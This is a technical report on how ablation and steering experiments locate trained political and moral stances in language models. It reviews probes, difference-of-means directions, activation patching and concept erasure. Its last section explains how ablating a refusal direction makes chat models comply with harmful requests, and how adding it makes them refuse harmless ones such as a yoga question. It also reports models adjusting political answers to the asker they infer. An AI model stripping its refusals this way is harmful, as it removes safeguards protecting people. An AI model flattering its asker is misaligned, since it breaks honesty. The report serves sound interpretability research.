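# How Trained Political and Moral Stances Are Represented in Language Models: Evidence from Ablation Studies

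## What it means for a language model to hold a stance

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them about abortion, taxes and immigration. When researchers give the models political questionnaires, the answers are usually left of centre. Newer studies use ablation, which means deleting or altering part of a model's internal activity while it answers. Researchers then check whether the political lean disappears and what else disappears with it.

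In this report, a model's stance is the side it takes in its own answers to a contested question. Using the word doesn't imply that the model has beliefs or feelings. A model can contain detailed information about politics without taking a side, and much of the difficulty in interpreting these experiments comes from separating the two.

### Inside the model

The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that recurs in this research, the list has 4,096 entries. It passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in that model, and each layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. If $h_\ell$ is the activation that enters layer $\ell$, then

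$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

where $a_\ell$ is what the layer's attention heads add and $m_\ell$ is what its feed-forward neurons add.

An attention head brings in information from earlier tokens. When the model reaches the word "it", for instance, a head can copy over what the stream holds for the noun that "it" stands for. A feed-forward neuron works on one token at a time. When a particular pattern is present in the stream, the neuron writes a fixed list of numbers back in. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

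Because every part of the model adds to a shared total, an experimenter can remove one contribution and let the rest of the computation run. That contribution can come from a head or a neuron, or it can be a direction, meaning a line through the space of activations along which some property of the text varies, such as how Republican or Democratic it sounds.

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how its heads and neurons respond, in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a base model, which has learned from speeches, party programmes and arguments about both, and will continue almost any of them with more of the same kind of text. In post-training, the developer trains the model to follow instructions and norms of behaviour. A common method is reinforcement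 learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. This produces an instruct model, the kind the public uses.

### Knowing, recognising and taking sides

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model seems to have picked up whatever voice each opening suggested, rather than holding a consistently progressive stance. It continued "Abortion access in America should be..." with "a right, not a privilege" and went on to argue for wider access, but it continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". The instruct model called abortion access a complex and sensitive topic and began a neutral summary of the arguments.

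The instruct model has knowledge of the dispute, since it can lay out the arguments. It can also recognise sides, in that its activations differ between texts from opposing parties. Tam earlier trained a simple classifier on those activations to tell Republican from Democratic politicians' tweets. Yet the model takes no side when asked about abortion. A model can have both abilities without holding a stance, much as a political reporter can describe both campaigns and guess a caller's party without endorsing anyone.

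Studies often conflate recognizing a stance, being able to express it, and holding it. If a classifier can predict party from a model's activations, the model recognizes party. Pushing the activations along the classifier's direction and getting a partisan speech shows that the model can write one. Neither result shows what the model does when a user simply asks for its view.

A model can also recognize which answer the asker wants and give it, which can look like a stance. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six frontier models 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of the items. When the asker began "As a conservative Republican", the share fell to 14–43%. When the asker claimed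 to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%, though it had less room to rise. In a follow-up on 30 of the most partisan questions, the models first had to say which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no introduction, they picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time.

Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a questionnaire partly measures how a model adapts its answers to whoever it infers is asking. They accept that the left lean under default prompts is real, and they treat the models' reports about the asker as behaviour that may not describe the underlying computation. The result still matters for ablation. If deleting a direction makes a model's answers less left-leaning, the deletion may have removed either a political position or an inference about who is asking.

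### Questionnaires and open prompts

The usual forced-choice instrument is the Political Compass Test, a quiz of 62 propositions on a public website. One proposition is that if economic globalisation is inevitable, it should primarily serve humanity and not transnational corporations (quoted in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025). The respondent can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. Researchers can let the model write its choice, or they can detect smaller changes by measuring the probabilities it assigns to the four answer labels.

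Gurgurov and colleagues tested seven instruct models in 14 languages and found that the larger ones were further towards the libertarian left, with exceptions in languages such as Turkish and Slovenian. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the questionnaire format as the only workable choice for an experiment with millions of responses, and cites earlier evidence that different questionnaires show a lean in the same direction.

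Open-ended prompts ask for an essay, a blog post or just a reply, and a human or another model then judges which side, if any, the text takes. This is closer to ordinary use than a forced choice, and it can give a different verdict on the same model. The simplest reason is that a model that would have answered "there are arguments on both sides" has to pick a side when the choice is forced. Tam suggests that this constraint may explain the left lean in earlier studies. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, had already given ten models the test's propositions and options without insisting on a choice. Every model failed to give a valid answer at least some of the time, and several almost never gave one. In a sample of the invalid answers, 95% stressed that the model could not express an opinion and 63% argued both sides.

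Balance cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the models also changed their answers when Röttger and colleagues asked them to write freely but take a clear side. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction on any proposition. This pattern looks like a tendency to agree with whatever a multiple-choice item asserts. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gives this response bias as a reason for adding open-text questions to its design.

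Free text does not shift every model's answers in the same direction. Röttger and colleagues found that economic answers moved mostly to the right in open writing. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen 3 models scored 1.9 points further left when they reasoned and wrote an answer before choosing than under direct multiple choice, though only 12 prompt set-ups per model allowed an exact comparison. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, accordingly describes the direction of the forced-choice effect as disputed. Some models also take sides when they are not forced to choose. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of writing tasks around Sweden's 2026 election, most of GPT's texts were neutral or ambivalent on 77 of 107 issues, whereas most of Grok's argued only in favour of the proposition on 50.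 The propositions varied in political direction, so these counts show a readiness to take sides but not a left or right lean. They suggest that not every model is as balanced as Tam's Llama.

Two forced-choice tests can also give conflicting results. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared eight flagship models on a Swiss election questionnaire and on 48 real Swiss referenda. On the questionnaire, the models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte. On the referenda, they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Some of that gap arises because the questionnaire had four answer options and the referenda had two, and the sample of eight models is small. But Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, both progressive and conservative, and a left-right score would misdescribe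 that pattern.

Debevc and colleagues ran the political compass test on eight models under 300 combinations of wording, language and format. Because they averaged over reversed answer orders, a model that ignores the propositions and always picks the first option scores (0, 0). The smallest model they tried, Gemma 3 1B, landed near that point, and its individual answers pointed left or right no more consistently than chance. So an ablation that only breaks a model's grasp of the questions will move it to the centre, which an incautious reader will mistake for the removal of its political lean. Changing only the language also often shifted scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points, so an ablation effect of half a point is hard to take seriously unless the experimenters held the prompts fixed or averaged over many.

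Moral stances have their own questionnaire, based on Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed from the early 2000s. According to the theory, moral judgement draws on a few distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty sometimes added as a sixth. In American surveys, liberals rest their judgements mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the five more evenly. Respondents rate how relevant each concern is to right and wrong, and how far they agree with various moral statements. Psychologists dispute whether the list is complete and how well it applies across cultures, but researchers can use its labelled categories to decide what to look for inside a model. Here too, a model might encode the fact that sanctity matters to many religious conservatives and identify a sentence that appeals to it, yet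 give it no weight in its own moral judgements.

### What developers say they train for

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) begins by stating that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction." The stated aim is for ChatGPT to be objective by default, with the user in control. OpenAI rejects the Political Compass as too narrow and instead uses about 500 open-ended questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased from five political angles. A grading model marks an answer down if it dismisses the user's view, amplifies it, presents a political opinion as the model's own, covers only one side, or declines to engage without good reason. By this measure, OpenAI's models stayed near-objective on neutral questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, though the grader was also an OpenAI model.

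In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

To meet the rubric, a model must show full knowledge of each side, answer without refusing, and take no side. Neutrality is therefore itself a trained behaviour, and ablation can test what maintains it, just as it can test what produces a lean.

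### Three hypotheses about where a stance sits

Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that separates left-leaning from right-leaning text, and they delete it as the model answers. The expected effect depends on how training stored the model's political stance.

A model's stance may be represented by a few directions in its activation space. If so, ablating those directions should weaken the model's lean while leaving it able to list each side's arguments and match a manifesto to its party. Refusal of harmful requests fits this pattern fairly closely, so it is the natural comparison.

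Or the stance is spread over many heads and neurons and entangled with knowledge, so that a view on the minimum wage draws on the same stored associations as facts about the minimum wage. Deleting one direction would then change little, because the other components still carry the view. Deleting enough of them to move the answers would also damage what the model knows. (Spread and entanglement could come apart. A stance might depend on a single direction that the model also needs for telling the parties apart.)

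The third possibility, which Tam argues for, is that post-training leaves the representation of left and right roughly as it was after pretraining and changes only how the model uses it. Post-training adds routing, a learned step from a recognised topic to a kind of response, such as hedging. If Tam is right, deleting the left-right direction from an instruct model should impair its recognition of partisan text but leave its answers as balanced as before. Deleting whatever does the routing should leave that recognition intact but remove the hedging, so that the model gives partisan answers like the base model's.

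A deletion that changes nothing is hard to interpret, because the stance may also be stored elsewhere or the deleted direction may have served only for recognition. Comparing base and instruct models would help, but questionnaires are poorly suited to this. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a finding that base models' survey answers vary too much with phrasing to reveal any bias. The comparison would therefore have to rely on open completions and measurements of the activations. Experiments also need to test what the model still knows and recognises after a deletion, because its answers alone can't show whether it lost only the stance or its grasp of the whole subject.

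## How a direction is found, removed and tested

Each of the three hypotheses predicts what should happen when experimenters delete a left-right direction from a model, so they first have to find one. They usually do this by feeding the model two kinds of text and comparing the activations.

### Finding a direction

The two sets of prompts should differ only in the property of interest, because the direction will also reflect any other difference between them. If the Republican statements in a collection mention guns more often than the Democratic ones, the direction will partly represent guns. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used two-option questions and randomised which option was labelled A, so that the direction would not represent the letter. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, paired 24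 questions on subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen and Tibet, with 24 similar questions on other subjects.

The model reads each prompt, and the experimenter records the activation at one layer, usually at the last token, where the attention heads have had the whole text to draw on. Subtracting one set's average activation from the other's gives the difference of means:

$$d = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}, \qquad v = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

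If $\bar{h}_{+}$ is the average activation over Republican statements and $\bar{h}_{-}$ the average over Democratic ones, the difference $d = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$ points from the Democratic average to the Republican one. Dividing $d$ by its length gives a unit vector $v$. For a new text with activation $h$, the dot product $h \cdot v$ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up) measures how far the activation lies towards the Republican end. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

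The alternative is to train a linear probe, which predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. A logistic probe turns that sum into a probability,

$$p(\text{Republican} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

and a fitting procedure adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the predictions match the labels. A ridge probe, the kind Frank trained, has a direct solution:

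$$w = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}y.$$

The matrix $X$ has one row of activations per prompt, $y$ holds the labels, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. In either case, the direction is $w$ scaled to length one.

The two methods can give different directions from the same data. A difference of means captures every average difference between the sets. A fitted probe gives less weight to entries that vary a lot within each set, and it can miss a real difference if another one already separates the labels. The direction also depends on the prompts. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used seven types of prompt to extract directions for the same behaviours. The resulting directions were clearly different but worked about equally well. So even when a direction works, it is risky to call it *the* direction for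 a property.

Every layer has its own activations and therefore its own direction. Researchers usually try all the layers on a set of validation prompts and keep the one where the intervention works best. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for seven behaviours in four small instruct models. The best layers fell between 11 and 16 in the three models with 32 layers, and between 17 and 19 in a Qwen model with 28. Picking the best of 32 layers will overstate the effect unless the final test uses new prompts, so Raj fixed the layer and strength before looking at the test set. The average gain in the probability of the targeted answer was 0.125 on the validation prompts and 0.124 on the test prompts, so in this case the selection barely inflated the validation result.

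### Adding and removing

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation as the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Ablation subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

$$h' = h - \alpha (h \cdot v)\, v.$$

According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to induce a behaviour, and ablating it gives evidence on whether the behaviour depends on it. If a model writes a partisan speech when a direction is added, this shows only that the direction is sufficient to produce partisan writing. If a left-leaning model becomes balanced when the direction is removed, its lean depended on that direction, at least for the prompts tested.

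A model with only two numbers per activation is enough to show what ablation does to everything else. Let the activation be $h = (2, 1)$ and let the political direction be $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length one. The component along $v$ is

$$h \cdot v = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2,$$

and with $\alpha = 1$ the ablated activation is

$$h' = (2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6).$$

The ablated vector's component along $v$ is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, so the removal was complete. Suppose the model also stores political knowledge along the direction $k = (1, 0)$. The reading along $k$ was 2 before the ablation and is 0.8 afterwards. The experimenter did not target $k$, but it overlaps with $v$. Their dot product, which for unit vectors is called the cosine, is 0.6. The reading along $k$ therefore fell by the removed component along $v$ times the cosine, or $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$. A third direction,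 $(-0.8, 0.6)$, is perpendicular to $v$, so its reading stays at $-1$. This is a simple example of entanglement, in which removing a direction damages whatever overlaps with it, in proportion to the cosine.

The strength $\alpha$ needs watching. After ablation the component along $v$ is

$$h' \cdot v = (1 - \alpha)(h \cdot v).$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the component entirely. At $\alpha = 2$ the component has its original size but the opposite sign. At $\alpha = 8$ it is minus seven times the original, so in the example it goes from 2 to $-14$, and the knowledge reading goes to $-7.6$. This is a strong push in the opposite direction, even though the formula is the one for ablation. Frank's strength sweep ran from 2 to 20, so every setting reversed the component. Such results show that the direction affects the output, but they are weaker evidence about what the model does without it.

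Two extensions come up often. A later layer can write a removed component back into the residual stream, so Arditi and colleagues removed it at every layer and token. And if a property occupies several perpendicular directions, the experimenter subtracts the component along each:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (h \cdot v_i)\, v_i.$$

### What to put in place of the deleted part

Ablating a head or a neuron requires choosing a value to replace its output, which the formula above doesn't show. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its value on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that an activation of zero has no special meaning, and later layers may never have received one in training. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024)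 adds that mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the chosen prompts, so anything constant across them, such as the fact that the text is in English, remains.

The choice of replacement value can decide the result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small Qwen model ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. When Yavuz instead gave the selected neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions, the margin barely changed. Their values were nearly the same for every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant that later layers relied on rather than information about a particular capital. The usual standard would have counted the 27% drop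 as evidence that these neurons hold the answer.

A direction has the same problem. Suppose Republican texts average 3 along $v$ and Democratic texts average 1. Ordinary ablation sends both to 0, which lies beyond the Democratic average and could itself push the model leftwards. To remove only the difference between the parties, the experimenter should send both to the midpoint, 2:

$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu) \cdot v\big)\, v,$$

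where $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two party averages. If a study reports that a model's answers moved after zero ablation, it is worth asking where zero lay relative to the two parties.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these methods on one scale. They take a pair of prompts with opposite answers, and write $m$ for the midpoint of a component's two values and $\Delta$ for the difference between them. They then set the component to

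$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the component keeps its own value, at $\lambda = -1$ it takes the value from the opposite prompt, and at $\lambda = 0$ it sits midway between the two. Zero, mean and resample ablation each put the component somewhere on this scale, but the position varies from prompt to prompt and experimenters usually don't check it. Ahmad and colleagues found that other parts of the model responded almost linearly between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = -1$. Below $-1$ the response levelled off, and they don't claim that their law holds there. If the activations are centred, an $\alpha$ of 8 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of roughly $-7$.

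### Activation patching

Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, in which the experimenter copies activations from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one component's activation with the saved one. If the model now gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this for each component shows which ones carry this information.

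Patching isolates whatever differs between the two prompts. Both are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so the comparison excludes the parts of the model that handle English and locations in general. For political stances, one could ask the same question about a Republican and a Democratic senator, but that would locate the model's knowledge of the senators' positions rather than its own stance. Copying activations from a base model into its instruct version would come closer to locating that stance.

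Copying activations from a working run into a broken one ("denoising") tests whether they are enough to restore a behaviour, while copying from a broken run into a working one ("noising") tests whether the behaviour depends on the activations that were replaced. Suppose a partisan answer requires two components, A and B. Noising either one will break the answer, but denoising only A will not restore it, because B is still broken. If instead either component is enough on its own, denoising one restores the answer, but noising one changes nothing because the other still produces it. An experimenter who only noised each component separately would then wrongly conclude that neither matters.

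### When the model seems to repair itself

Real models contain arrangements much like that "or". In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on 15 other prompts, then measured how much each remaining layer contributed to the most likely next token. In one example, they disrupted layer 18, and the attention in layer 20 contributed substantially more than before. This backup appeared even though the model was not trained with parts of its network randomly switched off, a method that might be expected to produce backups.

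Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that compensation in that study made up for about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% is usually still visible, but it is small enough to make an important component look minor.

Ahmad and colleagues think that some components always push against the answer, in proportion to the strength of the signal they receive. Deleting the signal also removes this opposition, which they think has been mistaken for repair. They tested this on true-or-false judgements in four instruct models. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 responded linearly to the signal's strength, as predicted, and 52 of those pushed against the answer. The team had chosen directions whose outputs favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may not hold for a model's components in general. Their explanation is simpler than one in which backup components switch on, and it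 is supported by tests at intermediate signal strengths, which deleting the signal entirely can't provide.

On either account, deleting one head or direction can understate its contribution to a political stance, so a small effect is poor evidence that the component was unimportant. Researchers who want to claim that a stance is widely spread should also delete several candidates together.

### What is left after a removal

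One way to check a removal is to train a new probe on the edited activations. If the new probe can still distinguish Republican from Democratic text, the ablation left some of that information behind. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a probe, removes its direction, and repeats on what remains until a new probe does no better than chance. The number of rounds roughly indicates how many directions carry the property, but each round also removes a little more of the other information in the activations.

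*LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) contains a theorem that explains when such repetition is necessary. Some linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the classes' average activations differ. For the usual convex loss functions, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least as large as its loss at the class's average activation, so if the averages are equal, the probe can do no better than giving every text the same answer.

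If the averages of two classes differ by $(1.5, 2)$, which is 2.5 times the $v$ of the worked example, removing $v$ with $\alpha = 1$ makes the averages equal, and linear probes stop working after that one step. If the experimenter had instead removed the direction $(1, 0)$, which some probe might well have found, a difference of $(0, 2)$ would remain for the next probe to find. Removing the exact difference of means therefore takes one round, while removing probe directions may take many. In practice, the experimenter can only estimate the averages from a limited set of prompts, and should test the new probe on other prompts.

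The method that gives the paper its name, least-squares concept erasure, achieves the same equality while changing the activations as little as possible:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally and independently in all directions, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a property with two values, this removes at most one direction in the rescaled space. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that plain ablation of a difference of means is a special case, valid when the activations average zero and need no rescaling. Real activations don't meet these conditions, so plain ablation usually changes them more than necessary.

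A new probe also reveals when an edit has reversed a component instead of removing it. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows that if an edit shrinks a component without deleting it, a new probe can compensate by changing its weights. The same algebra applies at $\alpha = 8$, where the gap between the two parties is seven times as large as before and has the opposite sign, so a new probe can still separate them.

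Information can remain in a model even when a probe fails to detect it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe can easily recover a property after linear erasure. Belrose and colleagues are more optimistic about linear methods for language models, because earlier work suggests that networks encode features in linear subspaces. They apply the erasure at every layer in turn, because later layers can also recompute a property from whatever it correlates with. Researchers studying a political stance need to know whether the model's later layers can use the information that remains, and they can find out only by examining the model's answers.

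### Probes that succeed on anything

A probe's success is informative only if the probe could have failed. Frank trained ridge probes on the 48 prompts described above, and they classified sensitive and ordinary questions with 100% accuracy in nine models, at every layer tested. This is not strong evidence that the models specially encode political sensitivity, because probes for food versus technology, trained on eight prompts of each kind, also reached 100%. So did probes trained on the original 48 prompts with randomly shuffled labels, from the third layer of Qwen3-8B onwards.

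The number of dimensions explains this. Each activation in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 entries, so the probe has 4,096 weights to fit 48 labels. Some set of weights will fit any labelling, even a meaningless one, unless the activations happen to be arranged in a very unusual way.

Frank then tested the probes on prompts they had not seen. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. With the true labels, Frank trained on five sensitive topics and tested on the sixth, so a probe that had only learned to recognize Tiananmen would fail on Tibet. Average accuracy was between 93.8% and 100% in the eight models tested this way. Each test had only two to eight prompts, however, and Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results. In a band of layers fixed beforehand, accuracy dropped from 94.8% to 78.8% for GLM-4 and from 99% to 83.3% for Phi-4. These accuracies are still far above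 chance, so these models do seem to have a general signal for political sensitivity, though it is less sharp than the best-layer figures suggest.

Frank ranks evidence about a direction in four levels. At the first, a probe fits the prompts it was trained on. At the second, it works on held-out categories. At the third, intervening on the direction changes the model's behaviour. At the fourth, the way the model fails after the intervention shows what the direction carried. If the model lost political knowledge along with a stance, that would be fourth-level evidence.

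Small samples also distort the measured cosine between two directions, which is often the basis for claims that they are entangled. Frank compared the political-sensitivity direction with one separating harmful from harmless requests. In Yi-1.5-9B, a safety direction estimated from 8 pairs of prompts gave a cosine of 0.83, which would mean the two directions were almost the same. With 120 pairs, the cosine was 0.06, which is nearly perpendicular. A small sample can also give too low a cosine. In an early layer of GLM-4, the cosine was $-0.11$ with 8 pairs and 0.93 with 120, although it fell to 0.16 when a broader set of political prompts defined the political direction.

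Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons, but the political direction came from only 24. Resampling those prompts in Qwen3-8B produced directions with cosine similarities above 0.95 with the original from layer 12 onwards. In GLM-4, the similarities were only 0.55 to 0.80, so the GLM comparisons are much less reliable than the Qwen ones.

### Checks on an intervention

The standard control is to repeat the intervention with a random direction. Any large enough intervention will disturb a model, and the control shows how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone. In Raj's experiments, the learned directions raised the probability of the targeted answer by 0.124 on average, while random directions of the same length raised it by almost nothing. But in *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) matched directions by how much each changed the model's output on unrelated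 prompts, and found that random directions produced 26.5% of the effect of a learned direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. Raj's random directions did little even when matched this way, so the size of their effect seems to depend on the model and the behaviour.

One random direction is not enough as a control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high strengths. Random directions are also a weak control because in thousands of dimensions they are almost always nearly perpendicular to the learned direction. Luo and colleagues found that directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the learned one had 73% of its effect. A larger effect than random directions therefore shows that the orientation matters, but the direction for a neighbouring concept might have had nearly the same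 effect.

A harder test is to compare the direction with directions for other concepts. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a direction for one task with four others of equal length. In Llama, the task direction had an effect of 0.82, and none of the others exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, it had an effect of 0.54, and three of the others had larger effects, between 0.61 and 0.67. For a left-right direction, suitable comparisons would be directions for formality, sentiment, or agreeing with the user.

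Agreement with the user deserves particular attention because Törnberg and Schimmel found that models adapt their political answers to the person they infer is asking. Luo and colleagues tested their direction on prompts where the user asserted something false, and on mirrored prompts where the user was right. The direction shifted the models toward the correct answer in all four combinations of model and measure when the user was wrong, but away from it in three of the four when the user was right. It had apparently made the models contradict the user whether or not the user was right. A political study can mirror its prompts by having a conservative and a progressive ask the same question.

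The next check is whether the intervention damages other abilities. Raj chose steering strengths that kept estimated losses within three percentage points on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. At those strengths, accuracy on school mathematics problems not used in that choice still fell by 10 points on average, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. On new questions from the original three tests, only 40 of the 55 chosen settings both stayed within the limit and had a clear effect on behaviour. General tests would not detect a loss of political knowledge, so the study also needs questions about party positions.

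Averages can also hide failures on individual questions. Tan and colleagues applied steering to 40 datasets, and in several of them it had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Part of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, even though the training data was randomised. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired prompts pointed the same way and when the two classes were well separated along the direction. When these conditions aren't met, a single direction probably describes the property poorly.

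A direction can also be tested on topics that were not used to find it. Raj extracted sycophancy directions from questions about language-technology research and applied them to political questions, and vice versa. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases and was statistically clear in 9. In the nine cases where steering had clearly worked on the subject the direction came from, the median effect on the other subject was 46.5% as large. Likewise, a left-right direction found from texts on abortion and guns should be tested on questions about trade or housing before it is called ideology.

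Finally, the model should be tested on free writing, because forced-choice questionnaires are unreliable measures of stance. Raj had another model score open answers from 0 to 4 for the behaviour in question. For sycophancy, the scores rose as expected, from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08, even though the same settings had succeeded in multiple-choice tests. Raj did not check the judge model against human ratings. Luo and colleagues compared their judge model with three human raters. Its agreement score was 0.56, below the minimum of 0.80 they had set in advance, so they relied on the human ratings for their main conclusions. A study of political essays should have people read at least a sample of them, because it is harder to tell balance from advocacy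 than to tell a right fact from a wrong one.

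## Refusal as the comparison case

Ablation has given its clearest results on the refusal of harmful requests. Developers add most of this behaviour in post-training, and researchers can test for it with public sets of harmful prompts and recognise many refusals by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". The refusal results therefore show what a strong effect looks like, which helps in interpreting cases where deleting a left-right direction changes a model's answers only slightly.

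### The single-direction result

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. After the team ablated the harmful-minus-harmless direction, the models refused far less often and wrote answers that a separate classifier marked as unsafe. The team also added the direction during 100 harmless requests, and the models refused requests they normally answer. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

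The ablation left most other abilities intact. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, where all five models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, subjects close to those that models refuse to discuss. These subjects are also close to politics, so this is the side effect that matters most for research on stances.

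Some of that loss seems to come from how the team found the direction, since a difference of means apparently picks up other content along with refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead found refusal directions by optimisation, and penalised any change to the model's answers to harmless requests. Ablating these directions reduced the TruthfulQA loss by about 40% on average across seven models.

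Arditi and colleagues offered their result as an existence proof and left open what the direction represents. It might be refusal itself, or it might be harm or danger, which then leads the model to refuse. The yoga answer fits both readings because the model refused and also cited a nonexistent danger.

### From a line to a cone

Passing both tests doesn't make a direction the only one. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They describe such a region as a concept cone:

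$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\},$$

where $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are perpendicular unit vectors. With $N = 2$ the cone is the quarter-plane between two arms at a right angle, and with $N = 3$ it is like the corner of a room. Negative weights are excluded because they could push against refusal. Adding any direction in the cone should make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it should stop the model refusing harmful requests without affecting its answers to harmless ones.

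The team found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models it tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The weakest samples got considerably weaker as the number of dimensions rose, especially in small models, and in Gemma 2 2B the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four, so five is on the high side for some of these models.

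Deleting any one of several directions can stop a refusal. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model refuses whenever its readings along $b_1$ and $b_2$ add up to more than 4. A harmful request has a reading of 3 on each, so the model refuses. Deleting either direction leaves a total of 3, so the model answers. A harmless request has readings of 0, and adding 5 along either direction makes the model refuse. Each direction therefore passes both of Arditi's tests, although refusal depends on both directions.

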